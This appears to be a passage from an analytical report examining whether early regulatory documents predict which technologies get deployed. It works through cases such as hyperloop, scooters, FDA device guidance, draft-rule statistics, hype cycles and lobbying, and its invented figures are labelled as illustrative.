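The biggest problem with the comparison is that it includes only famous technologies that people deployed in some form. Regulators wrote early about three of the five and late about the other two. The deployment rate is 100 percent in both groups, so these cases can't show any effect of early attention, however carefully one dates the documents.

The obvious remedy is to add technologies that failed, starting with hyperloop, a proposed system of pods traveling at very high speed through nearly airless tubes. In July 2020 the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Pathways to the Future of Transportation* (2020) set out how the department would handle inventions that don't fit any one of its agencies, including hyperloop. At the launch an official said that hyperloop projects were as eligible for federal grants as magnetic levitation trains, according to Mass Transit's *USDOT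 releases policy document on emerging transportation technologies*. Global Railway Review's *Hyperloop guidance document published by USDOT and NETT Council* (2020) took the document as a sign that the country was "one step closer" to hyperloop. Six months later the department's *Hyperloop Standards Desk Review* (2021) said that the technology was continuing to mature and that the industry wanted clearer rules.

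Virgin Hyperloop carried two of its employees along a test track in Nevada in November 2020 and shut down at the end of 2023. No hyperloop carries paying passengers. The European Commission's *Fact-Finding Study on Options for the Possible Further Support* (2025), written by consultants, found that none of the seven European developers they consulted expected a working route before 2035 to 2040. Propulsion and some other components were fairly advanced, but track switching, evacuation and long stretches of vacuum were not. Developers estimated the cost at €20 million to €36 million per kilometer before stations, land and vehicles. The consultants thought it was too early to regulate.

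Hyperloop is therefore a false alarm as of December 2026. Developers may still deploy one, but even if they meet their own target dates, the guidance will have come at least 15 years early. The case also weakens the idea that companies ask for guidance when they're nearly ready to sell, because hyperloop companies asked when they had only a short test track.

Libra is another false alarm, as are the radios that NHTSA proposed for all new cars in 2017 and gave up on in 2023. Air taxis, small electric aircraft that take off vertically, can't be classified yet. The FAA issued a rule on training their pilots in 2024 and was still working toward regular flights "in the near future" in 2026.

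Shared electric scooters are the opposite case. In September 2017 the startup Bird put rental scooters on sidewalks in Santa Monica, California. The city had no rules for such a business and filed a criminal complaint against Bird that December. It started a pilot program with permits a year after the scooters arrived. By then shared scooters were in dozens of cities, and Americans took about 38 million trips on them in 2018. Nobody studying official documents in 2016 would have predicted this, because the scooters used cheap parts that already existed and the company didn't wait for permission.

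E-cigarettes went on sale in the United States around 2007, two years before the FDA's first public warning about them and nine years before its main rule. Ride-hailing apps that used ordinary drivers' cars started in San Francisco in 2012, and California issued its rules for them in 2013. Chatbots may belong on this list too.

Hyperloop received early regulatory attention but has not been deployed, and scooters were deployed without it, so early attention is neither sufficient nor necessary for deployment. One good example is enough to establish each point, but not how often either outcome occurs, because the count depends on how long someone searches. A longer search would turn up more failures, and nobody can say when the search is complete.

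### An illustrative example with 100 technologies

In an example with invented numbers, companies eventually deployed 40 of 100 technologies. Regulators had noticed 32 of those 40 in advance, along with 36 of the 60 that were never deployed.

| | Deployed | Not deployed | Total | Share deployed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Regulators noticed** | 32 | 36 | 68 | 47% |
| **Regulators did not notice** | 8 | 24 | 32 | 25% |
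| **Total** | 40 | 60 | 100 | 40% |

A new official document should raise an investor's estimate of a technology's chance of success by seven percentage points, from 40 to 47 percent. The investor knows only that the technology is one of the 68 that regulators noticed, and 32 of those succeeded. Someone who studied only the 40 successes might conclude that officials are very good at spotting what is coming, because regulators noticed 80 percent of them.

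Regulators' silence is more informative in this example. Only 8 of the 32 technologies they ignored are deployed, or 25 percent, so silence lowers the estimate by 15 percentage points.

If regulators had noticed only 6 of the 60 failures instead of 36, then 32 of the 38 noticed technologies, or 84 percent, would have been deployed, but the share of deployed technologies that regulators noticed would still be 80 percent. The base rate matters too. If companies deployed only 10 of the 100 technologies and regulators still noticed 80 percent of the successes and 60 percent of the failures, a technology mentioned in a regulatory document would have about a 13 percent chance of deployment, compared with 10 percent for all technologies.

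Regulators noticed three of the five real technologies early, or 60 percent. If the five were a random sample of successful technologies, the true share could plausibly be anywhere between 15 and 95 percent. But they weren't chosen at random, and the comparison includes no failures.

### Lists drawn up in advance

A better sample would come from a list written before the outcomes were known, so that hindsight couldn't influence what went on it. British officials made such a list in autumn 2019 for the Regulatory Horizons Council, a committee that advises the government on which rules new technologies need. They spent six weeks collecting innovations that they thought would reach the market within ten years, and ended up with 542 entries.

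For *The Prioritisation of Future Innovations* (2020), consultants for the business department (BEIS) sorted the entries into 151 groups by technology and purpose. They scored each group on its likely benefits and on how much a change in regulation could help, then scored the top 44 in more detail. Systems that assist drivers came first, aircraft that take off vertically or from short runways came second and fourth, and hyperloop came tenth. Scooters had no category. They were already on the streets of many cities abroad, and the officials were looking for technologies still to come.

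Hyperloop ranked high partly because council members had asked the consultants not to mark down technologies for being far from the market or having poor evidence behind them. With those penalties, hyperloop and hydrogen fuel cells tended to drop out of the top 20. Health technologies made up about a third of the entries but appeared only twice among the 31 leading groups, partly because the consultants saw little room to change how Britain regulates them. The ranking therefore placed hyperloop above most new medical treatments, but it wasn't a forecast of which technologies would succeed or arrive soon.

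The council then chose four subjects for its first reports: genetic technologies, fusion energy, unmanned aircraft and medical devices (Regulatory Horizons Council, *Potential Priority Areas for the Council*, 2020). The choice followed the ranking only loosely. Unmanned aircraft had missed the top 20 and appeared only on a supplementary list. A group of government departments had asked for the work on genetic technologies, and the council also wanted subjects that would interest the government of the day.

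Three of the four were already in use somewhere, so they can't be used to test whether early attention predicts deployment. Fusion can, but it is too early to know the result. In 2020 British companies hoped to run demonstration reactors by the mid-2030s, and the government was aiming for a prototype power plant by 2040.

The full list is more useful than the four choices. Researchers could check which of the 151 groups had reached routine use by the end of 2029, when the ten years are up, and compare the 44 that the consultants examined closely with the 107 they set aside. They would have to clean the data first. The Regulatory Horizons Council's *RHC Horizon Scan Background* explains that the officials gathered entries from news alerts, magazines and technology blogs, and entered the same innovation again when it turned up in another source, so a much-publicized idea could count several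 times. The entries also describe things the officials already thought would reach the market, so the share that reaches routine use should be higher than for inventions in general. Some groups are also very broad. AI, big data and machine learning was the main technology in 109 of the 542 entries, and something in a group that broad is almost certain to reach routine use.

Older lists would give results sooner. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Critical technologies* reviews the British government's attempts to pick priority technologies since 2013. But the government meant to support those technologies with money and policy, so it would be hard to tell whether it had foreseen their deployment or helped bring it about.

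The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, publishes a regular report on technologies it expects to spread within two to seven years. The third edition covers connected vehicles, quantum sensors, digital health tools and synthetic media (computer-generated images, sound or video). It is also the first edition to look back at earlier picks, but it covers only some of them, concentrating on those that have developed significantly, so a reader can't use it to work out how many have stalled.

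## Statistical studies of draft rules, delay and investment

Nobody keeps a list of the technologies that regulators ignored, but the US government publishes every draft rule. Researchers can therefore follow a full set of drafts, including abandoned ones, and calculate how often agencies finish their rules. This base rate doesn't measure how often companies deploy the products.

### How many drafts become final rules

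Yackee and Yackee (2012), in *Testing the Ossification Thesis*, searched for every draft rule published between 1950 and 1990 by the Department of the Interior, which manages federal land and wildlife. They found 2,792 and searched the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, for the final version of each. The department finished nearly 90 percent of them. After 1975, about 90 percent of the finished rules took less than two years from draft to final version.

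The study tested a claim by many law professors that rulemaking has "ossified". On this view, courts, Congress and the White House have added so many requirements since the mid-1970s that agencies take too long over rules or give up on them. But the Interior Department published over 50 percent more drafts and final rules per year after 1975 than before. An earlier study by the same researchers, covering rules across the government from 1983 to 2006, found that drafts subject to extra steps, such as White House review, didn't take significantly longer.

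They counted a draft as a failure if they couldn't find a final rule or if the department had formally withdrawn the draft. When the department revised a draft and published it again, they usually kept the original date, so a rule held up by a long dispute counts as slow rather than failed.

Based on publication alone, a draft rule from Interior had a nearly nine-in-ten chance of becoming final.

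### How long rules take

The Cato Institute, a think tank that generally opposes regulation, examined 361 major rules that agencies finished between 2005 and 2014. The median time from a rule's first appearance in the Unified Agenda to its final publication was 401 days. Nearly half took less than a year, 34 took between five and ten years, and six took more than ten. Agencies had issued 22 of the rules without a draft or an earlier agenda entry, and excluding those raises the median to 440 days.

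The median underestimates how long a new rule is likely to take, because the sample contains only finished rules. Suppose an agency starts ten rules, finishes five within a year and is still working on the other five a decade later. A study of only the finished rules would show that the agency takes a year or less, but an accurate forecast at the start would have given each rule an even chance of taking more than ten years.

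Public Citizen, a consumer group that favors stronger regulation, used the same agenda to argue the opposite. Its *Regulatory Delays Reach New Heights* (2016) puts the average time to finish an economically significant rule at 2.4 years, and at a record 3.4 years for rules finished in 2015. Part of the disagreement comes from comparing an average with a median, because a few rules that take a decade raise the average a lot but hardly affect the median.

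In both groups' studies, the time a rule takes varies by agency. Cato found that the federal Medicare and Medicaid agency typically took just over a year, while the EPA's air office took two and a half years. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration took about a decade by Cato's count and 12.5 years by Public Citizen's.

Public Citizen's most useful finding for new technology is that economically significant rules that began with an advance notice took 4.4 years on average, twice as long as those that didn't. The notice may not cause the delay, since agencies probably ask for advice on the rules they find hardest, but an observer who sees one can still expect a long wait.

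### Projected dates and changed requirements

The agenda also gives a projected date for each step of a rule. Groseclose (1994), in *Reinventing the Regulatory Agenda*, checked the dates the EPA gave for its clean air rules in seven editions of the agenda, from October 1989 to October 1992. The agency missed 86 percent of its dates for publishing drafts, by almost five months on average, and missed its dates for final rules by nearly four months. It revised over 80 percent of its projections, and the new dates were almost six months later on average.

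Congress had set deadlines for 44 percent of these rules, and the EPA postponed and missed those about as often as the others. The FAA's failure to meet five deadlines for drones was therefore ordinary, but its delays were unusually long. Groseclose's averages may be too low, because a three-year record can't contain a delay of more than three years. On the other hand, Congress greatly expanded the EPA's clean air work in November 1990, so the agency may have been later than usual in that period.

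A final rule can also differ greatly from its draft. Leahey (2026), in *Only One-Third of Proposed Regulatory Obligations Survive to the Final Rule*, used software to compare 954 drafts with their final rules between 2016 and 2026. He broke each document into single obligations, such as a sentence requiring an operator to inspect equipment. Only 32 percent of the draft obligations survived in recognizable form. About 13,700 disappeared, and agencies added about 6,700 new ones. The survival rate was 57 percent at the Treasury and 19 percent at the Interior Department.

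The software compared only wording, so it counted an obligation as gone if the agency kept the requirement but completely rewrote the sentence. The true survival rate must therefore be higher. Leahey acknowledges this but argues that if agencies mostly edited their drafts, reworded obligations would outnumber deleted ones. He found more than six deletions for every rewording.

Sally Katzen remarked that an agency is "invested" by the time it publishes a draft, and the high completion rate fits that. But agencies seem more attached to having a rule than to its details. A draft is good evidence that a rule is coming and much weaker evidence of what it will require. A company that designed its aircraft around the right-of-way provisions in the FAA's draft for long-range drones would be taking a considerable risk.

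### Why new technologies may be different

Many of Interior's rules were routine. By the late 1980s, most rules from its Fish and Wildlife Service concerned endangered species, and the service had made that kind of decision many times under the same statute. Regulators had no such precedent for deciding whether a crop duster should give way to a delivery drone.

Yackee and Yackee chose Interior partly because its main agencies had existed throughout the 40 years. That choice excluded the EPA, created in 1970, and the Department of Transportation, which opened in 1967, so the best long record of draft rules omits the agencies that regulate cars, drones and industrial chemicals. Yackee and Yackee cite a 1990 book by Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst that describes a change resembling ossification at NHTSA in the mid-1970s.

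Measuring delay from the draft also leaves out the stage where rules on new technology get stuck. The FAA's rule for small drones took effect 18 months after the draft, and the EPA published its final rule on nanomaterials 21 months after its draft. Both intervals would have looked normal at Interior. But the FAA took three years to produce its draft after Congress ordered one, and the EPA published its draft seven years after it first asked companies for voluntary reports. NHTSA withdrew the third draft with a known outcome, a proposal to require radios in all new cars, after six years. Three cases are too few to give a completion rate for new technologies, but they suggest that the period before the draft deserves more attention than the period after it.

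Political priority also affects how quickly agencies finish rules. By the end of 2012, they had finished 61 major rules under the health insurance and banking laws that Congress passed in 2010, according to Cato. A median for all major rules combines these urgent rules with ones that nobody in the White House was pushing.

Finally, the studies of draft rules leave out guidance, which is what agencies most often issue about new technologies. Connor Raso, whose work Yackee and Yackee summarize, compared guidance with binding rules at five agencies, including the FDA and the EPA, from 1996 to 2006. He found only about eight significant guidance documents for every 100 rules. But for gene therapy and self-driving cars, agencies issued a long series of guidance documents and few or no binding rules.

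### The FDA's 2007 report on nanotechnology

Official documents might also change how fast companies develop a technology. The FDA task force's report on nanotechnology is a useful test because it was early and vague. The task force found the agency's powers adequate for drugs but warned that nanoscale ingredients might change how the agency regulated a product. For almost four years, until the draft guidance came out, a company developing a nanomedicine knew that the rules might change but not how.

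Kwon, Youtie and colleagues (2022), in *How does regulatory uncertainty shape the innovation process?*, tried to measure whether this slowed the conversion of research into products. They collected 41,321 papers on nanoscale drug delivery and 2,705 on synthetic biology, the design of new biological parts and organisms, from 2003 to 2012. They then counted the US patents that had cited each paper by the end of 2019, since patents usually cite the published research they build on. They chose synthetic biology as the comparison because it was a similar young field whose regulators had made no such announcement. If patent citations to nanomedicine papers fell relative to those for synthetic biology papers after 2007, the FDA's report might be the reason.

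Nanomedicine papers did fall behind in citations, but not until several years later. The gap was not significant for papers from before 2007, or for those from 2008 and 2009. It was significant only for papers from 2011 on, or from 2010 on when the team counted only citations in the first seven years. The gap was concentrated in papers on the newest topics, and the number of nanomedicine patents worldwide did not fall.

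The team ruled out some other explanations. Other scientists went on citing nanomedicine papers as often as before, so the research hadn't become less important. The team also tested 2005 as a false publication date for the FDA's report and found no effect. The faster growth in the number of nanomedicine papers didn't explain the gap either.

The timing is still a problem for the theory. Nearly all the patents that cited a 2012 paper must have come after the draft guidance, when the uncertainty had eased. A 2008 paper spent its first years in the period of greatest uncertainty, yet papers from that year showed no measurable loss. Research decisions made in 2010 could affect patents filed in 2013, which helps the theory somewhat but doesn't explain why the earlier papers showed no such loss.

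Synthetic biology may also have changed. In 2010 researchers announced the first cell to run on a genome made in a laboratory. A burst of synthetic biology patents would produce the same gap even if nanomedicine had not changed.

As a further check, the team counted applications for FDA premarket approval with "nano" in the product's name or description, and found three in the year before the draft guidance and 15 in the year after. But premarket approval is for high-risk medical devices, not drugs. An application also requires years of evidence, so the guidance could at most have encouraged companies to file for products they had already developed.

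The study is therefore weak evidence that a vague document slowed development. The earlier research it reviews is also divided. Kira Fabrizio found that American electricity companies invested less in new assets where the rules on renewable energy were unstable. But German power companies didn't necessarily postpone investment when they were unsure about Europe's carbon market, because some had strategic reasons to go ahead.

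### The first device of its kind

Better evidence comes from the FDA's approval of high-risk medical devices, such as pacemakers and the stents that hold arteries open. In 2002 Acorn Cardiovascular thought the agency was about to approve its device for enlarged hearts. Instead the FDA recommended a much larger trial, which took three more years and cost $30 million. Stern (2014), in *Essays in the Economics of Health Care*, describes this as an extreme case of a common problem, in which a company with a new kind of device doesn't know what evidence the agency wants.

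Stern studied 847 devices over three decades, grouped by the code the FDA gives each type of product. The first device in a code spent 7.2 months (34 percent) longer in review than the first one to apply after its approval. Companies with new drugs didn't have this disadvantage. Stern estimated that the delay cost a company more than 7 percent of what it spends to bring a device to market. Small private companies were less likely to go first, perhaps because they couldn't afford the wait.

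Stern found little evidence that the delay came from reviewers needing time to understand a new technology. The FDA sometimes creates a new code for a modified version of a familiar device. For example, it had reviewed defibrillators for years before it approved ones with two electrodes in the heart instead of one. Among heart devices, the first product in a new code took five to seven months longer even when the agency had approved similar technology before. Uncertainty about what an application should contain seems to have delayed both reviewers and companies.

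Stern then looked at what happened when the FDA wrote this down in guidance on four groups of heart devices, published between 2008 and 2010.

| Device | Guidance published | Average review before | Average review after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug-coated stents | March 2008 | 15.4 months | 8.8 months |
| Catheters that destroy faulty heart tissue | August 2008 | 14.3 months | 9.4 months |
| Heart valves | January 2010 | 11.8 months | 9.0 months |
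| Other stents | April 2010 | 13.5 months | 8.0 months |

To allow for other differences, she matched each device with two similar ones that had no guidance. She estimated that guidance cut review times by 6.1 months, or about 40 percent. The published version of her study, *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), reports the same advantage for later devices and calls the effect of guidelines meaningful.

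The estimate is based on only 15 applications that companies filed after the guidance. The FDA also chose which devices to write about, and it may have picked those it was already learning to review quickly. If slow applications were still pending when Stern collected her data, the later reviews would look shorter than they were.

More importantly, this guidance came too late to count as early regulatory attention. The first company with a drug-coated stent applied in 2002. By the time the FDA published its guidance six years later, it had received applications for five such stents and approved four, so the guidance helped later companies rather than the first ones. The FDA's reviews of gene therapies also became much faster after the first product, before it had published any guidance on particular diseases, which suggests that experience alone can shorten reviews.

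### Lighter rules for familiar devices

If unclear requirements hold companies back, removing requirements should have a larger effect. The FDA sorts devices into three classes. Makers of high-risk Class III devices have to run clinical trials, which costs about $75 million on average. Makers of Class II devices only have to show that their product resembles one already on sale, at an average cost of $24 million and a delay of ten months. Makers of Class I devices generally just register their factories.

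Rogers (2023), in *Regulating the Innovators*, compared types of device that the FDA moved to a lower class with similar types that it did not. After a move from Class III to Class II, patent filings and applications to the FDA tripled, and the number of companies entering the market for the first time rose tenfold. After a move from Class II to Class I, patent filings rose by 40 percent and the prices of procedures using the devices fell by a quarter. Serious injuries and deaths from defective devices did not increase significantly.

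Companies can foresee such changes only vaguely. The FDA worked for about ten years on moving daily-wear soft contact lenses to Class II before doing so in 1994. Rogers found no sign that patent filings in the affected types had diverged from the others before the FDA acted, so companies apparently either waited for the decision or didn't know it was coming. This supports treating a change in legal status as a much stronger signal than the discussion before it.

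But the FDA moves devices to a lower class only after watching them in use for years, so the study can't show how regulation affects a technology that nobody has yet sold. It also measures the effect of cheaper approval, and a document that only clarifies the requirements should have a smaller effect.

### Telling managers about AI regulation

In *How Would AI Regulation Change Firms' Behavior?*, Lee, Larsen and colleagues (2019) tested the effect of prospective regulation directly, through a survey experiment with more than a thousand American managers in healthcare, transportation and retail. They randomly chose some managers to read about a form of AI regulation, then asked everyone about their plans. Because the choice was random, differences between the groups should come from the text.

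Managers who read about the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a general bill introduced in Congress that April, were willing to use AI in about 16 percent fewer business processes than managers who read nothing about regulation. Plans changed less among managers who read about what their own industry's regulator (the FDA, NHTSA or the Federal Trade Commission) was doing.

Managers who read about regulation also planned to spend more on AI strategy and less on training staff and buying software. Among those who read about the general bill, strategy's share of the planned budget was three percentage points higher. Planned use of AI fell more at companies with revenue under $10 million. It fell in healthcare and retail but not in transportation, where NHTSA was taking a light approach. In healthcare, managers who read about regulation planned to file more patents.

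The survey measures what managers said a few minutes after reading a paragraph, which may have little to do with what their companies did. It took place in 2019, before today's AI chatbots, and concerns companies that would use AI, not develop it. It is mainly useful for comparing responses to a general bill with responses to a specific agency, since everything else was the same.

### Vague warnings and specific instructions

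Taken at face value, these studies suggest that vague attention slows companies down and specific guidance speeds them up. In its 2007 report, the FDA told companies that the rules might change and that details would follow, which is when a firm gains most by waiting. The guidance on stents specified which tests to run.

The evidence is better for the second half of this pattern than for the first. Stern's comparison is small but direct, while Kwon and colleagues found a gap whose timing doesn't fit. The AI survey supports only part of the pattern. Managers who read about a specific agency reacted less than those who read about a general bill, but regulation still made managers more cautious overall. Specific announcements may therefore do less harm than general ones, without being beneficial.

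What a document requires matters as well as how precise it is. An agency could publish very specific guidance that required a trial no small company could afford, and fewer companies would enter the market. Rogers's results show that companies respond strongly to the cost of approval, which even the clearest guidance may leave unchanged.

Specific guidance is also hard to separate from late guidance. The FDA could tell companies exactly how to test a drug-coated stent because it had already reviewed several. It had much less experience with nanomedicine in 2007, so more precise guidance might have been wrong. A fair comparison would need specific guidance on a technology that was still immature. The FDA's 1991 guidance on gene therapy is close to such a case, but American patients still waited decades for an approved product.

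The effects are small next to the lead times for self-driving cars, small drones and gene therapy, which run from seven to 26 years. Guidance took about six months off the review of a heart device, and a pioneer lost about seven months. Those months matter a great deal to a company that can expect only three or four years alone on the market. But an investor estimating when a technology will arrive would learn more from whether it works and whether it can legally be sold than from how clearly the regulator has described its requirements.

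## Whether regulators respond to technical maturity, publicity or lobbying

An official document is good evidence that a technology is coming only if the technology's progress led officials to write it. They might instead have been responding to publicity, company lobbying, an accident or a scandal. Each explanation can be tested by checking whether the supposed cause came before the document and whether officials did little when that cause was absent.

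### Measuring the four causes

The natural measure of technical maturity is the number of trial applications for gene therapy and test mileage for self-driving cars. Engineers also use NASA's technology readiness levels, which run from 1 (someone has observed the basic principle) to 9 (the system has worked in normal operation).

Test mileage can be a misleading measure of technical maturity. Google's self-driving cars had driven about 300,000 test miles by August 2012, nine months before NHTSA's first policy statement on automated vehicles. Waymo, the project's successor, had driven about 20 million miles on public roads before it opened its driverless service to the public in 2020. NHTSA was responding to the start of serious testing, long before the technology was ready to deploy.

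Publicity is easier to measure. Researchers can count newspaper articles or use Google's search data, although the search data start in 2004 and show only a term's share of all searches.

Spending totals can't show whether drone or robotaxi companies lobbied harder before a particular draft. Organizations that lobby the US government must report how much they spent each quarter and which agencies they contacted, but not how much they spent on each agency. In *Caring but sharing unintentionally*, Park (2022) divided each report's total equally among the bodies it named. If Amazon reported $4 million and named the House, the Senate, the FAA and the Treasury, this method would count $1 million as spent on lobbying the FAA, even if Amazon had spent a tenth of that on drones.

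Petitions and meeting records are better evidence because they concern a particular rule. The White House office that reviews draft rules has to log its meetings with outsiders. Steven Croley found in 2003 that more than 80 percent of these meetings included what he called narrow interests, and 56 percent included only those interests. *Science Use in Regulatory Impact Analysis* (Costa, Desmarais and Hird, 2015) cites his figures.

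### The hype cycle

The consulting firm Gartner introduced the hype cycle in 1995. In this model, a breakthrough attracts publicity, and expectations climb to a "peak of inflated expectations" before there is much proof that the technology works. Expectations drop into a "trough of disillusionment" after early users report problems, then recover more slowly as people learn what the technology is good for. The cycle ends when use becomes mainstream.

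According to Shi and Herniman's *The role of expectation in innovation evolution* (2023), most of this happens before many people use the technology. The S-curve, an older model, tracks the number of users, so it can't predict anything until the first users appear. The hype cycle covers the earlier period, but it is unclear whether it measures expectations or visibility, which can move in opposite directions. For example, a fatal crash increases news coverage of self-driving cars but makes people expect less of them.

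Few technologies seem to follow the full hype cycle, from excitement to disappointment to widespread use. In *The hype cycle model*, Dedehayir and Steinert (2016) looked for this pattern in Gartner's own data and found inconsistencies in the firm's reports. The Economist's *Free exchange* column tracked technologies through Gartner's charts and estimated that perhaps a fifth completed the cycle. Of those that reached the disappointment stage, six in ten never recovered.

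If both estimates describe the same group, about 50 out of 100 technologies fall into the trough, of which 20 recover and 30 don't. The other 50 either spread fairly smoothly or never had a clear peak and crash. The column extended work by the investor Michael Mullany, who reviewed 20 years of Gartner's charts. He also found that major technologies had gone unnoticed even as they became mainstream, according to *Worth Reading* (2020), a short summary of his analysis.

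These estimates depend on which technologies Gartner's analysts chose to chart and where they placed them. Still, they suggest that publicity is a poor forecast. A regulator who wrote about every technology at its peak of publicity would raise many false alarms, and one who waited for publicity would miss some of the technologies that mattered.

Self-driving cars are among the better fits for the hype cycle. Gartner put them at the peak in 2015, Cruise collapsed in 2023 and 2024, and Waymo then expanded quickly. Gene therapy boomed in the 1990s, slumped and then recovered. Bitcoin has had several booms and crashes, which a single cycle can't describe.

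### Downs's issue-attention cycle

Public concern about social problems may also follow a cycle. *Up and Down with Ecology* (Downs 1972) describes five stages. First, only experts worry about the problem. Second, a dramatic event alarms the public, and people are confident that the government can fix it. Third, they gradually learn what a solution would require, including from themselves, and fourth, they lose interest. In the last stage, the problem gets only occasional attention, but the agencies and programs that the government set up in the meantime usually survive.

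Downs thought that a problem was likely to go through the issue-attention cycle if it hurt only a minority, came from arrangements that benefited a majority or a powerful minority, and was no longer exciting. Accidents with new technologies often meet all three conditions. Robotaxis, for example, hurt few people and are convenient for many more.

If Downs is right, documents should cluster just after an alarm, and agencies should keep producing them after the public has moved on. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested the idea by comparing 79 Gallup polls that asked Americans to name the country's most important problem with 2,071 changes to US government organizations between 1933 and 1982, such as the creation or replacement of an agency.

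Government activity peaked in the same decade as public concern in seven of 12 policy areas, and in the following decade in four more. The government's peak came first only in social welfare. If the peaks had fallen at random across the five decades, only two or three areas would typically have matched. In the areas where the data allowed a comparison, agencies were on average 66 percent more active after the peak decade than before it.

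Matching by decade is coarse, however. An agency opened in 1971 would match a burst of public concern in 1979, although the concern couldn't have caused the agency. The link was also weaker when only new organizations were counted, with five matches and three areas where the government moved first. Peters and Hogwood distinguish cycles set off by a crisis, such as a war, from those set off by a new government's priorities. A crisis can raise public concern and government activity at the same time, without one causing the other.

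### Attention to rules already under way

To study attention to individual rules, Costa and colleagues counted the scientific articles cited in each of the 101 economic analyses that US agencies published with their most expensive draft rules between 2008 and 2012. The median was three and the highest was 258. They compared these counts with the number of public comments on each rule, White House meetings about it, and Washington Post articles about the agency in the previous 90 days.

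Agencies cited more science when a rule attracted more attention. Each extra meeting was associated with about one more citation, and each extra article with about half a citation. The association with comments was weaker and disappeared after adjustment for the length of the analysis. Comments are also hard to treat as a cause, because most arrive after an agency has published its draft. An agency that expected opposition might have added the citations in advance.

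The study can't show whether attention makes an agency start a rule, because every rule in the sample had already reached the draft stage. It does suggest that outside pressure changes how thoroughly agencies defend the rules they draft.

### Lobbying and patents

Park's study comes closer to addressing whether lobbying affects deployment. It covers 64 large American companies that lobbied federal agencies, and about 16,000 of their patents, from 1999 to 2013. Park argues that rules are written around existing products, so a company with something new needs officials to make room for it. For example, when Thomas Edison wanted to bury his electric wires in New York, the city allowed only utilities to lay lines underground, and nobody knew whether electric light would count as a utility.

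Park measured changes in regulation by the length of the federal rules for each industry, and adoption by how often later patents cited an invention. When the rules grew by 1 percent following lobbying, novel patents received about 2.5 percent more citations a year, and less novel ones received about 4.6 percent fewer. If that is right, lobbying helps new technologies spread but hinders improvements to older ones.

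The measurements are rough. A longer rule isn't necessarily more welcoming to a technology, because although Park left words such as "must" and "prohibited" out of the count, the rest of a sentence banning the technology would still add to the rule's length. Patent citations measure other inventors' interest, not sales. And because the sample contains only companies that lobbied, it can't show how their technologies would have done without any lobbying.

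Lobbying also seemed to leak technical knowledge to competitors, and patents with unusual content lost citations as a result. One lobbyist told Park that rival companies often hire the same political consultants. A company with a technical lead may therefore prefer not to lobby, so an absence of lobbying is weak evidence that no new technology is coming.

### Crypto's election money

Cryptocurrency companies have spent far more openly than the others. Their super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts if they don't coordinate with candidates, put roughly $130 million into the 2024 elections. They helped defeat Sherrod Brown, one of the two senators who had warned Visa and Mastercard about joining Libra. Eight months after his defeat, Congress passed the GENIUS Act, the stablecoin law the industry wanted.

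Crypto PACs spent more than $170 million of the roughly $260 million they had available in 2026, according to Grigera Naón (2026), in *Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms*. PaidForPolitics' *Who is spending to shape crypto regulation?* gives a similar figure from election filings, $168.1 million by November 11, about a third of which was spent opposing candidates. The largest share, $64 million, was spent trying to keep Brown from returning to the Senate, but he won.

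Fairshake, the largest of the networks, claimed a success rate of about 92 percent. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows that this rate is weak evidence that its money changed results. Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was already the favorite, and 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of its $154.5 million went to candidates who lost. If its money had made no difference and each competitive race had been a coin toss, it would still have won about 83 of the 92 races, or 90 percent.

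The money could still influence Congress through fear, since a member might support a bill to avoid becoming the next target. White thinks that much of the industry's influence came from this fear, and that the 2026 losses have weakened it. But in September 2026, before those losses, the Senate blocked the Clarity Act, a broader bill that the industry wanted. One success and one failure aren't enough to establish what the spending achieved. The spending doesn't explain why officials first took an interest in cryptocurrency, because they had published their first documents a decade before the 2024 campaign.

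### How quickly officials responded

The time between an event and the official response gives another clue. An event that prompted a document should usually come shortly before it.

| Event | Official response | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook announces Libra, June 2019 | A House committee chair calls on it to stop | Same day |
| A Cruise robotaxi drags a pedestrian, October 2023 | California suspends Cruise's permits | About 3 weeks |
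| Gartner puts self-driving cars at the peak, August 2015 | NHTSA says widespread use is near, January 2016 | 5 months |
| Jesse Gelsinger dies in a gene therapy trial, September 1999 | The FDA asks every trial for yearly reports, March 2000 | 6 months |
| Amazon shows its delivery drones on television, December 2013 | The FAA publishes a draft rule, February 2015 | 14 months |
| Searches for bitcoin reach a record, December 2017 | The EU proposes its crypto law, September 2020 | 33 months |
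| TerraUSD collapses, May 2022 | Congress passes a stablecoin law, July 2025 | 38 months |

Officials reacted fastest when they could identify one company or one trial to act against. Sending a letter or suspending a permit takes days, while passing a law takes years, so the differences in speed partly reflect the kind of response. Congress had ordered the FAA to write its drone rule almost two years before Amazon's announcement, so the publicity probably had little to do with the draft rule.

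Some regulatory documents came before the height of the publicity. The Treasury's 2013 guidance appeared when a bitcoin cost about $50, three weeks before the price first passed $200 and eight months before it passed $1,000. The SEC's report on token sales came out five months before the 2017 search record. The market was already growing when each document appeared.

### Products that nobody lobbied for

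Technical maturity, publicity and lobbying are hard to separate as causes, mainly because they tend to rise together. A company with a nearly finished product hires lobbyists and invites journalists. In April 2016 Google, Ford, Uber, Lyft and Volvo formed a coalition to press for federal action on self-driving cars. Their spokesman was David Strickland, who had run NHTSA when it issued its 2013 statement. The agency published its full policy five months later, but it had promised the policy in January, before the coalition existed, so the timing is weak evidence that the coalition's lobbying worked.

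Park's method doesn't fully solve this problem. It uses a company's lobbying of Congress and the White House to isolate the effect of regulation, and assumes that this lobbying affects an invention only by changing the rules. But a company may lobby Congress hardest in the years when it expects its invention to succeed.

Cases in which one cause is present without the other are more useful:

| | Companies pressed officials to act | Hardly anyone did |
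|---|---|---|
| **Product ready** | Small commercial drones: exemptions in 2014, a general rule in 2016 | Nanoparticle sunscreens and, before 2019, dollar stablecoins: years without an official document |
| **Product not ready** | Hyperloop: federal guidance in 2020 | Self-replicating nanomachines: a British study, but no rules |

In this small set of technologies, officials responded more to pressure than to technical readiness. Stablecoins drew more official attention in July 2019 than in May, although the product was much the same. In between, Facebook and 27 partners had announced their own version. Hyperloop companies got federal guidance years before they could have a product to sell.

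These are memorable cases, so they may not be typical. Petitions for new rules would give a fairer test, because agencies keep public records of them, including those from companies that later failed. Suppose researchers found 100 petitions, half of them for products that eventually reached customers. If agencies had acted on 20 in each half, they would be responding to whoever asked. If they had acted on 30 for the successful products and 10 for the failures, they would be showing some judgment about which technologies would work, or helping them succeed.

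### Verdicts on the five technologies

The table scores each explanation by whether the cause came before the documents and whether officials were quiet without it.

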